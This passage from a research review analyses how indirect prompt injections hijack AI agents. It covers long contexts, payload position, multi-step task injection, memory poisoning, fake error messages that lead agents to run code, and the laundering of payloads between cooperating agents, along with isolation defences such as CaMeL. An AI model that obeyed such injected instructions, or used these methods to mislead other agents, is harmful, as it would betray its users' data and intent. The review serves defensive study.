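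The tests covered twelve models with three payload templates each. In 35 of the 36 comparisons, agents did something unsafe more often with the payload alone than with the harmless material included, and the other was a tie. The average rate of unsafe outcomes was about 9 percent with the harmless material and 18 percent without it. With Qwen3.5-397B, for example, removing the material raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent under the most effective template, which presents the payload as important.

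The harmless material also made agents less likely to recognise the attack. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how well each agent understood the threat, and the average score was lower with the surrounding material in all 36 comparisons. Agents were less likely both to notice the attack and to obey it, as one would expect if they were overlooking the payload. This is some of the best support for the idea that dilution can protect a user.

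But when Li and colleagues removed the harmless material, they also removed everything the agent needed for the user's task. An agent that opens an email to summarise it and finds only an injected instruction has nothing else to work on, so it may follow the instruction more because it has no task material than because there is less text. The experiment also compared some surrounding text with none, so it can't show what happens when a page grows from 1,000 words to 50,000.

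### Contexts of 200,000 tokens

A busy agent's context can be many times longer than any of these documents. Guo and colleagues' comparison of file lengths was too small to help here. The closest evidence is Hadeliya and colleagues' padding experiment, in which GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful requests as the context grew and Grok 4 Fast refused fewer.

GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect better judgement. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, its score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent, and its score on harmful ones fell to about a third. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than at 200,000, but its abilities had declined further. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly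 less often and completed slightly more of the harmful work.

An agent could stop refusing harmful requests and still ignore injected instructions, so these results don't measure hijacking. The loss of ability is more directly relevant. Grok 4 Fast could not finish even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so an injection test at that length would probably record a very low attack success rate. But the agent could become vulnerable again once somebody improved its handling of long contexts.

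Some refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and the share of these late refusals tended to grow as the text got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. If hijacked agents behave similarly, a model with a long context might stop partway through the injected instructions, after it has looked up or sent something it shouldn't have.

### Do newer models still get worse with length?

Hadeliya and colleagues' models date from 2025, and newer ones handle long contexts better. But all the recent tests still find some decline.

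- *ATLAS* (2026) measured 26 models on contexts of 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million, while some other models dropped abruptly.
- *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on up to 512,000 tokens. Longer contexts made models significantly worse at tracking a changing state and at learning patterns.
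- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every one became less accurate, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points.
- *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well at 128,000 tokens until the task itself became harder, at which point their scores collapsed.

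OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, so these results are slightly behind the leading models. They suggest that a current agent is less likely to collapse completely at 100,000 tokens, as Grok 4 Fast did, and so less likely to resist an injection only because it is confused.

Injections could become more or less effective in longer text, depending on which abilities decline. An agent that loses track of a changing situation might also lose track of which requests came from its user. But if models learn patterns less well from very long contexts, the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking may weaken there too. These four benchmarks test neither possibility, since they measure ordinary tasks with no attacker.

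### Dilution or position?

Adding text to a document dilutes the payload and the user's instructions, making them a smaller share of the whole. It can also change their position, moving them further from each other or from the point where the model begins its answer. Liu and colleagues consider both explanations plausible for their length results and don't claim to have separated them.

Studies of ordinary tasks have tried to separate the effects of length and position, and have reached different conclusions. Several found a clear effect of position. *General Decision Models* (2026), for example, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made the least use of facts in the middle of a context. But position can't be the only cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put all the relevant evidence immediately before the question, and performance still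 fell about as much as it had with the evidence elsewhere. The study concludes that length alone hurts performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that extra text reduces a model's performance only when it competes with the relevant evidence for the model's attention. The paper draws on 126,473 trials with five small open models. Adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not reduce performance in one of them. Across all five, the amount of attention left on the relevant evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance fell, while length explained 2 to 8 percent.

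If the same is true of injections, what an agent has read should matter more than how much it has read. An inbox contains many more sentences that could pass for instructions to an assistant than a novel does. Hadeliya and colleagues saw a hint of this with GPT-4.1-nano, whose performance suffered least from padding with fiction and most from padding with descriptions of other tasks. However, the five models in the competition study have at most 3 billion parameters, so neutral text's lack of effect on them may not carry over to much larger models.

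Two of Phan and colleagues' defences, Reminder and Sandwich, incidentally test whether position matters. Each adds a small amount of text to a document of about 5,000 tokens, so the document dilutes both, but Reminder comes before the document and Sandwich comes after it, next to the model's answer. On Llama 3.1 70B, the longer document eliminated Reminder's protection but left Sandwich's intact. This suggests that position explains the difference, although the two defences are also worded differently, and Sandwich did become less effective against the adaptive attacker.

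Position could be a particular problem for agents because the user's request usually comes near the start of their context, while the newest email or web page comes at the end, where payloads worked best in LongPIBench. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also declined faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could keep the user's request and the payload at fixed distances from the model's answer and add harmless text only before them. Any rise in hijacks could then come only from dilution or length itself. Researchers could also keep the total length fixed and move only the user's request. Repeating the request after each long document should help at any length if distance is the problem, but fixing dilution would require having the agent read less text.

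## Whether more steps give an injection more power

A long job involves more decisions as well as more text. If the third of forty hotel pages contains a payload, that payload is still in the context when the agent compares prices, writes to a colleague and books a room. The model processes it again before each action. A payload on one page might therefore have many chances to work, even if the agent is no more likely to obey it at any single step.

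*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this attack persistence and proposes to prevent it by handling tool results in separate agents. If an agent has the same chance *h* of starting to obey at each of the *m* decisions it makes after reading the payload, the chance that it obeys at some point is 1 − (1 − h)^m. The same formula applies to an agent that reads many payloads, but here the attacker has to plant only one. If h is 2 percent, the chance is 18 percent with ten decisions left and 64 percent with fifty.

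The argument relies heavily on h, the chance that the agent obeys the payload at each decision, staying constant. An agent that ignores a payload once may well keep ignoring it, since little about the payload has changed and the context now contains an example of the agent ignoring it. Suppose the agent obeys 15 percent of the time at the first decision and 1 percent of the time at each of the next ten. The chance that it obeys at least once is then 23 percent, compared with 83 percent if the 15 percent applied every time. Having the payload stay in context matters more when the agent can't act on it until a later step, for instance because it lacks the right tool.

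### Early and late payloads in short runs

Wen and colleagues support the argument with AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had no defence. They sorted the runs by the number of tool calls and by which call first returned the payload. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Tool calls in the run | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
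| 2 | 15.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% | – |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

Payloads from the first call succeeded more often in longer runs, and at every run length, earlier payloads succeeded more often than later ones. Persistence would explain both patterns, but it should also produce similar success rates wherever the same number of calls remain, and the rates differ widely. With one call left, the attack succeeded 15.9, 35.0 or 5.9 percent of the time, depending on the length of the run. With two left, it succeeded 40.3 or 15.4 percent of the time. Some of these groups may be very small, since 15.4 percent could be 2 hijacks in 13 runs and 5.9 percent could be 1 in 17.

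The zeros for the last call probably come from how the last call is defined. AgentDojo's attack goals generally require a tool call, such as sending an email or moving money. An agent that obeyed the payload would therefore make another call, and the payload would no longer be in the last result.

This explanation assumes that Wen and colleagues counted the calls in the attacked runs. They define length as the number of tool calls "required to complete a task", which sounds like a property of the task, but they don't say whether they counted calls with or without an attack. The zeros suggest they counted attacked runs. If they had used the length of the clean task, an agent could have read the payload in the last expected result and then made an extra call for the attacker. GPT-4o-mini was hijacked in 31 percent of cases overall, so it would be surprising if this never happened at any of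 the three lengths.

If obeying an injection adds steps, hijacks may explain why longer runs look more dangerous. Suppose 100 tasks each take two calls, the payload is always in the first result, and the agent obeys it in 30 tasks, adding two calls to each. The 70 two-call runs then have an attack success rate of zero, and the 30 four-call runs have a rate of 100 percent. Longer runs appear easier to hijack, but the hijacks caused all of the extra length.

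Wen and colleagues also plot attack success by length, multiplying each rate by the share of runs with that length. The result peaks at 9.2 percent for runs with two calls. Given the rates in the table, two-call runs would have to make up at least 58 percent of the total to reach that peak, but the paper reports that the median AgentDojo task takes three calls. Wen and colleagues apparently counted length differently in the table and the plot.

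Two other differences between the groups could explain some of the pattern. The table sorts runs by when the payload first appeared, which implies that it could appear again, so agents that saw it early may also have read it more often. The groups may also contain different mixes of tasks. Attacks on this model succeeded 57 percent of the time in AgentDojo's Slack suite and 14 percent in its travel suite, so a length common among Slack tasks would show a higher attack success rate even if length itself had no effect.

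The breakdown by length covers only GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-5.1, the same attack succeeded in 3.8 percent of undefended cases, so there would be few hijacks to break down by position.

### Most late payloads go unread

Choosing the payload's position before the run begins avoids some of these problems. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (May 2026), Rashidi wrote 20 office tasks, each meant to take three tool calls, and placed a payload in the result of one of the first five calls. The attacker's goals were to leak a calendar, redirect an email, leak a file, grant someone extra permissions, and delete data. An attack counted as a success only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent took.

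On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 60 percent when the payload was in the first position to zero when it was in the fourth or fifth. Rashidi also recorded whether the agent made enough calls to reach the payload, so the success rate can be calculated for only the runs in which the agent read it.

| Payload's position | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Hijacks | Attack success rate | Success rate once read |
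|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second call | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third call | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth call | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth call | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the drop happened because agents finished before they reached the payload. In one task, the user asked what meetings they had that week, and the agent answered from the calendar without opening the contact list, which held the second-position payload. If agents that reached the second position had obeyed at the same rate as at the first, the attack success rate would still have fallen from 60 to 23 percent, close to the 20 percent that Rashidi observed. Every task ends before the fourth position, so only agents that made unnecessary calls reached the fourth and fifth.

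Agents may also have been less inclined to obey later payloads, but the samples are too small to be sure. The difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be chance (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.18). Pooling every position after the first gives 6 of 19, and the difference from the first position is borderline statistically significant. The runs that reached later payloads also came from a different mix of tasks. In the four file tasks, where the agent usually had to search for a file before reading it, the attack worked twice at the first position, three times at the second and once at the third.

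Rashidi suggests that a few harmless tool results establish what the task is about, which makes a later payload easier to dismiss as irrelevant. Persistence is another possible explanation, because a later payload has fewer remaining decisions to influence. But in the traces Rashidi describes, the agent obeyed the payload in its next action. If that is typical, an early payload gains little from the extra decisions that follow it. Recording the step at which each hijack begins, in a much larger sample, would help settle this.

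Some of the runs that missed the payload may have done so because of a software bug. Rashidi reports that the bug kept the payload out of the tool's output for five combinations of task and position.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was never hijacked at any position, but it also used its tools much less. With the payload in the first result, it made no tool calls in 9 of 20 runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but never followed the injected instructions. These runs are decent evidence that the model resists early payloads, but they can't show whether its resistance changes with position.

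The study also varied the maximum number of turns, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. Its conclusion gives success rates at the first position of 60, 60 and 65 percent with limits of three, five and seven turns. Its study design table gives 10, 65 and 65 percent, and describes a limit of three as blocking the attack. The detailed results agree with the conclusion, and the abstract also describes success as stable across the three limits, so the design table is probably wrong. Either way, raising the limit hardly tests persistence, because the agent usually finishes within three calls and a higher limit doesn't make it run longer.

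Rashidi recommends checking at least the first tool result for payloads, because 12 of the 18 hijacks happened there. That advice suits tasks where the agent often stops after one or two calls. An agent comparing forty hotels will read the later pages too, and an attacker who knows that only the first result gets checked will put the payload in a later one.

### Starting the agent at the payload

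*Who Pays the Price?* tested how the steps before a payload affect an attack, using a simulated online shop and a web agent called BrowserUse. The attacker wanted the agent to buy a particular product. The agent started at the shop's home page, the search results, the product page, or the text containing the payload. The attack succeeded 70.8 percent of the time when the agent started at the home page and 97.2 percent when it started at the payload.

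The researchers looked through the runs and attribute the gap to agents that failed before they reached the payload. If agents that reached it obeyed equally often in both conditions, about 73 percent of the runs from the home page must have reached it. They therefore treat their attack success rates as lower bounds for more capable agents, which will get lost less often. However, starting at the payload also removes the browsing history from the context. Earlier browsing could still have made agents slightly more resistant, and this comparison couldn't detect that.

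Other tests of timing had mixed results on whether early payloads succeed more often. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, compared payloads in the first screenshot with payloads in later ones, such as the last email in an inbox. Attacks on both Claude models tested had consistently high success rates, but Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late payloads and Sonnet 3.7 to the early ones. Guo and colleagues' test of reading order on GPT-5.4, described earlier, also found no clear trend.

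### Attacks spread over several steps

The payloads discussed so far are fixed text that stays in the context, but an attacker who can supply text at several points might make better use of a long run. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that do this. One, called task injection, divides the attacker's goal into tool calls and adds intermediate actions that connect them to the user's task. For example, if the user asks for a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the first injected text gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox. Sending an email then seems less out of place.

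The next table compares this attack, which had up to five turns, with AgentDojo's standard single message.

| Model | Single message | Task injection over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The result for GPT-5.1 is the most worrying, because the model would have looked nearly immune if it had been tested only with the single message. But the two attacks differ in more than length. The single message is a fixed template that developers have been able to train against since 2024. In the longer attack, another language model writes each text after seeing what the agent did, and revises it if the attack stalls. Unlike somebody who posts a hotel review, that attacker can watch the agent and control several of the things it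 reads.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns. Success against GPT-4o rose from zero with no turns to about 80 percent with five, while success against Qwen-3 levelled off at around 90 percent after three. Allowing more rounds of revision helped less, and they conclude that the number of turns matters more. An attacker allowed five turns can still succeed on the first, so raising the maximum should never lower the success rate. Each turn also adds another payload, so part of the increase comes from repeated attempts. A fairer test would compare two attackers with the same number of adaptive attempts and let one of them put its whole argument in a single tool result.

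Some evidence suggests that a different attack depends on the user's request losing influence over time. In what Jiang and colleagues call objective drifting, product descriptions in a web shop gradually push an agent that should look for low prices toward another aim, such as a preferred brand. No single description looks like an attack. The attack succeeded 73.7 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 79.2 percent on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request at every round cut those rates to 31.0 and 51.7 percent. The same repetition did much less against task injection, where success fell from 79.9 to 66.7 percent on GPT-4o and stayed at about 21 percent on GPT-5.1. A reminder is less useful if the agent treats the extra actions as part of the job.

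Some payloads can also persist after the run ends. Many agents save notes about the user and retrieve them in later conversations. Jiang and colleagues hid false user preferences in emails, code and product pages, and agents stored them as facts about the user. When a later task called for something the agent would normally refuse, it could use those memories as a justification. The attack worked 51.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 and 38.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that task injection never hijacked. Splitting a long job into several short ones doesn't necessarily remove the payload if the agent has this kind of memory.

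### Payloads that quote the conversation

A long conversation also gives an attacker more to refer to. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can read, but not change, the user's earlier, harmless conversation with the agent, perhaps through a malicious plug-in. The attacker picks out a detail, such as a failed bank transfer, and writes a single payload that presents the harmful action as a way to deal with it.

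On AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the attack success rate from 20.3 percent for the benchmark's own attack to 33.8 percent. On InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, it rose from 40.8 to 87.3 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 67.4 percent for AgentDojo, but in the results table that number is the share of user tasks completed under attack.)

Much of the gain came from persuasive writing rather than from the conversation. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, the basic attack succeeded 24.6 percent of the time. Adding a detail from the conversation alone raised this to 29.5 percent, while rewriting the payload alone to sound urgent or important raised it to 38.0 percent. Doing both raised it to 44.6 percent. Han and colleagues don't report how many runs these figures are based on, so the 6.6 points that the conversation added to the rewritten attack could be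 partly noise.

Still, knowing what the user is doing should help an attacker choose a goal that fits the task. In the online shop, BrowserUse bought the attacker's product 70.8 percent of the time when it was in the category the user was shopping for, and 30.6 percent of the time when it wasn't. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the attack succeeded 5.6 percent of the time.

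It is unknown whether a longer conversation would help an attacker more. Every conversation in *ContextLure* had five messages, and the attack always came at the same point. A longer conversation would presumably contain more details an attacker could use, but an attacker needs only one good detail.

### What happens inside the model

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for the points inside a model where an injection takes effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called a state, for every token. Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model with 28 layers.

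Probes on these states distinguished commands that were instructions from the user from commands in text that the user wanted processed. They scored 0.924, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the link from training between quotation marks and a command's role. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

The researchers then tested whether changing this signal would change what the model does. They took one request that needed a weather tool and another that needed a calculator, and copied the part of the state that lies along the role direction from one to the other. Up to layer 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82 to 98 percent of the time. The model's states therefore distinguish instructions from data in earlier layers than those where an edit along that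 direction affects its actions. (Both requests came from the user, so the direction evidently carries information about more than role.)

Editing the model's states along the role direction barely reduced the success rate of real injections in AgentDojo's Slack suite, from 34.6 percent to 33.8 percent. Editing along a direction calculated from the difference between hijacked and resisted Slack runs reduced it to 21.2 percent. These results complicate the finding by Ye and colleagues that attacks work better when a model confuses who is speaking. Perhaps the confusion predicts hijacks but a simple edit cannot correct it.

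The edit's effect also depended on the layer and token. Without the edit, 84 percent of 96 attacked runs ended in a hijack. Editing layer 20 at the last token before the next action cut this to 31 percent, while editing a random token had almost no effect. The same edit at layer 24 worked about as well in one-step runs but failed in longer ones.

| Steps in the run | Number of runs | Attack success, edit at layer 20 | Attack success, edit at layer 24 |
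|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 3 or more | 44 | 38.6% | 84.1% |

The same runs appear in both columns, so extra steps caused by hijacks can't explain the gap between the two layers. Edits that covered more text or more layers avoided the problem. Over all 96 runs, a single edit at layer 24 left attack success at 54.2 percent, while editing the whole tool output at that layer lowered it to 32.3 percent. Editing a single position at both layers 20 and 22 lowered it to 27.1 percent.

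A likely reason is that a payload takes up many tokens, and the model can draw on any of them when it chooses an action. Editing one position leaves the others unchanged. Between layers 20 and 24, the model's attention to the markers around the tool output rose from 0.312 to 0.445, which is consistent with the model rereading that material. Yu and colleagues don't claim to have found the components responsible. The long-run figures come from 44 runs on one small model from 2024.

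These results support part of the persistence argument, since they suggest that a payload's influence is spread across the context and that one correction can't easily remove it from a long run. But the layers all belong to a single decision, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent obeys a payload it ignored at an earlier step.

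## Whether separate agents contain a hijack or spread it

Splitting a job between several agents might stop a payload from influencing every later action. If one agent handles the whole Lisbon trip, with the inbox, flights and hotels in a single context, a payload in a hotel review can influence the entire job. The same payload can influence only the hotel worker if a lead agent gives the inbox, flights and hotels to separate workers, each with its own context.

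Whether the damage stops there depends on what the worker sends back. Suppose a worker that reads the payload obeys it with probability *p*, and a worker that has obeyed passes the attack on to the lead agent with probability *s*. The chance that one poisoned page hijacks the lead agent is then p × s, compared with p for a single agent that reads everything. If p is 10 percent and s is 5 percent, splitting the job cuts the risk from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. But if the lead agent believes whatever its workers report, s is close to 1 and splitting gains almost nothing. It can even make things worse if the workers run on a cheaper model with a higher p. (A worker that can send email or spend money can also do harm by itself, whatever s is.)

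### How AgentSys isolates untrusted text

Wen and colleagues built AgentSys to keep s low. It handles each tool call in four steps.

1. The main agent chooses a tool, such as a mailbox search, and lists the fields it wants back, such as a hotel's name and check-in time. It has to do this before it sees any results.
2. The runtime calls the tool and gives the raw result to a new worker. The worker sees the result, the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's history.
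3. The worker fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, a standard format for structured data.
4. The runtime checks the format, adds the values to the main agent's context and discards the worker's context.

A worker can call more tools, and each result goes to another worker below it. Before a worker takes an action with side effects, such as sending an email, a separate model called the validator compares the action with the user's request. The validator never sees the raw results, so a payload in them can't reach it directly. If the validator rejects the action, another model, the sanitiser, deletes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

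Wen and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to find out which ones mattered. The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.66% |
| Isolation alone | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.19% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.62% |
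| Isolation and validator, no sanitiser | 57.7% | 52.5% | 1.54% |
| Isolation, with every result sanitised | 50.9% | 53.2% | 0.18% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.78% |

This is a direct comparison of one context with several on the same tasks. Isolation alone prevented about 93 percent of the hijacks but lowered ordinary task completion by about 7 points, a loss that the full system recovered. Sanitising every result stopped the most attacks but probably also deleted text that the agent needed. On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, attacks on the full system succeeded 4.25 percent of the time.

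The return format doesn't stop a worker from passing on a payload, because the runtime checks only that the reply is valid JSON, and a text field can hold any text. When Wen and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that told the worker to add an extra entry to its reply, the success rate rose to 1.43 percent. When another model kept rewriting the payload, the rate reached 2.06 percent overall and 6.9 percent in the banking suite. Limiting replies to numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers would leave an attacker much less room, but many jobs need at least some free text.

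No attack succeeded in runs with four or more tool calls. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that isolation stops payloads from persisting. That explanation is consistent with the system's design, but the attack success rates for the individual suites imply only about six hijacks in 949 attacked cases, four of them in banking. That is too few to show much about whether the number of tool calls matters.

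The evidence on completing longer tasks is a bit better. As a share of all tasks, successes on those needing more than three calls rose from 19.1 percent without a defence to 24.6 percent with AgentSys, while successes on shorter tasks fell from 44.5 to 39.8 percent. A cleaner context may help with long tasks. The 38 percent drop in completion that the paper reports from short to long tasks doesn't measure difficulty, because the two figures it compares add up to the overall completion rate and so depend on how many tasks are in each group. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

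### Designs with guarantees

AgentSys makes hijacks rarer but doesn't rule them out. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides an agent into two models. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole job. A quarantined model handles untrusted text, such as an email that needs summarising, but can't call tools. A special interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from, so that developers can add rules such as never sending private data to a stranger.

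The planning model never reads the emails, so a payload in one can't add a step to the program. It can still influence which planned steps the program takes, or change a value it uses. If the plan is to book the hotel with the best reviews, a fake review may determine which hotel the program books.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes two simpler designs. In map-reduce, a separate model call reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether a hotel has a lift. A program or another model then combines the answers without reading the documents. In context minimisation, the runtime removes text from the context once it is no longer needed. For example, a shop's assistant could turn a customer's message into a database query, then delete the message before writing a reply.

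| Design | What it guarantees | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan | Take a step that nobody could foresee before reading the text |
| Map-reduce | A poisoned document can change only the answer about itself | Compare documents closely, or follow a lead from one to another |
| Context minimisation | Deleted text can't directly influence later steps | Go back to the original wording |

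Context minimisation aims to keep a payload from persisting in the agent's context, but it doesn't protect the step at which the agent reads the payload. In the runs Rashidi described, the agent obeyed the payload in its next action, which would often be too early for the deletion to help.

All three designs suit jobs that the user can specify in advance, so an open-ended request such as "clear my inbox" is a bad fit, especially for CaMeL. In Wen and colleagues' tests, CaMeL stopped every attack, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 30 percent of ordinary tasks when using it. IsolateGPT, another design based on separation, also stopped every attack, but its completion rate was 6 percent.

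CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models presumably write plans that cover more of what might happen.

### How one agent launders a payload for another

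These guarantees can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, one sent messages, and a lead agent coordinated them. The database contained a payload with instructions to also send the data to an outside email address.

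The payload didn't change the plans of the database agent or the lead agent, but the lead agent's program pasted the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as the user's instruction, so its planning model read the payload as part of a legitimate order and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if a team has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text shape an agent's plan, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to each other.

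Their fix, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message, and the interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output. The sending agent therefore has to pass text from the database as a variable, which the receiving agent can forward without its planning model reading it.

To test this, they created MultiAgentDojo, which keeps AgentDojo's tasks but divides the tools among two to four specialist agents under a lead agent. They ran each model on 949 attacked cases in each condition.

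| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. Such attacks were rare here, but the benchmark's payloads weren't written to exploit it, and an adaptive attacker would write payloads that do. Multi-CaMeL's protection depends on its interpreter, which can miss some indirect ways for untrusted text to influence a value. On AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL lowered average task completion by another 3.2 points.

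MultiAgentDojo could have shown whether a team is easier to hijack than a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the two only without attacks. Completion was the same, at about 68 percent when averaged over the five models. (The paper's own averages, 71.0 and 71.7 percent, don't match its figures for the individual models.)

Attackers can also pass malicious instructions to the lead agent through a worker's report. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) used files and web pages that imitate an error message saying the user must run a file to read it. The worker accurately reports the error, and the lead agent asks another worker to run the file. Averaged across models, malicious web pages got three popular agent frameworks to run the attacker's code 45 to 64 percent of the time, while earlier injection attacks almost never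 succeeded. Resistance to direct commands offers little protection because the attack doesn't require the first worker to obey one.

### One agent and several on the same questions

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran the clearest comparison of one agent with several. They wrote 180 questions about invented events and hid the answers in a store of files, along with one or more forged records that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could spot the forgeries, because they were dated before the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every real record had. The lead agent either searched the files itself or sent a worker agent to search them. In the coding assistant Claude Code, the lead was Opus 5 and the weaker worker was Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, the lead was GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker worker was GPT-5.6 Terra.

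| Product and forgery | Lead agent reads | Weaker worker reads | Equal worker reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forgeries at once | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forgeries at once | 99 | 122 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | not tested |

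The numbers are wrong answers out of 180. Delegation did almost no harm when the worker was as capable as the lead agent, but it did a lot of harm when the worker was weaker. This matters in practice because people often delegate to save money by using cheaper models. Codex's lead agent, working alone, fell for the correction notice nearly every time, so the paper's abstract is right about only some forgeries when it describes lead agents as almost never wrong by themselves.

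Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent, but in their results the whole system did a little better than that. The combined forgeries succeeded 136 times against Haiku 4.5 alone and 75 times against the whole system, so Opus 5 seems to have corrected some of its worker's mistakes.

Opus 5 could correct more of Haiku's errors when Haiku's reports included the warning signs. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs, but only 96 of Haiku's reports mentioned it. The system gave the wrong answer after 22 percent of the reports that mentioned the missing line and 64 percent of those that didn't. The same pattern didn't appear with the archivist's note, so a missing warning can't be the whole explanation.

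The forgeries in these attacks were false information, and the agents resisted explicit instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, so the attacks weren't hijacks as defined here. The results show how a worker's mistake reaches the lead agent, but not how often a worker obeys a command.

The evidence on actual commands is harder to interpret. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested emails that tell an agent to run code and steal the user's login keys. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 2 to 4 percent of the time against a single agent and 56 to 80 percent against a team of agents. But the team tests also used a different payload and software framework, so the results don't show that the number of agents caused the difference.

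In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 payloads each, on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They did not test an agent working alone. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43 percent of the time, and attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. Both figures are on the high side because the models dated from 2024 and the paper reports the highest rate among three of them.

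Paul and Nandy report that four defences together cut the overall rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent, though their own figures for each category average about 3.2 percent. One of the defences, cryptographic signatures on messages, reportedly cut attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent. This is surprising, because a signature proves only who sent a message, and a hijacked agent can sign a poisoned one. Perhaps most of the reduction came from the record of each message's origin, which Paul and Nandy added along with the signatures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, grades most of the evidence for multi-agent defences C, compared with A or B for most of the evidence on attacks through tools and retrieved text.

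### Does the risk grow with the number of workers?

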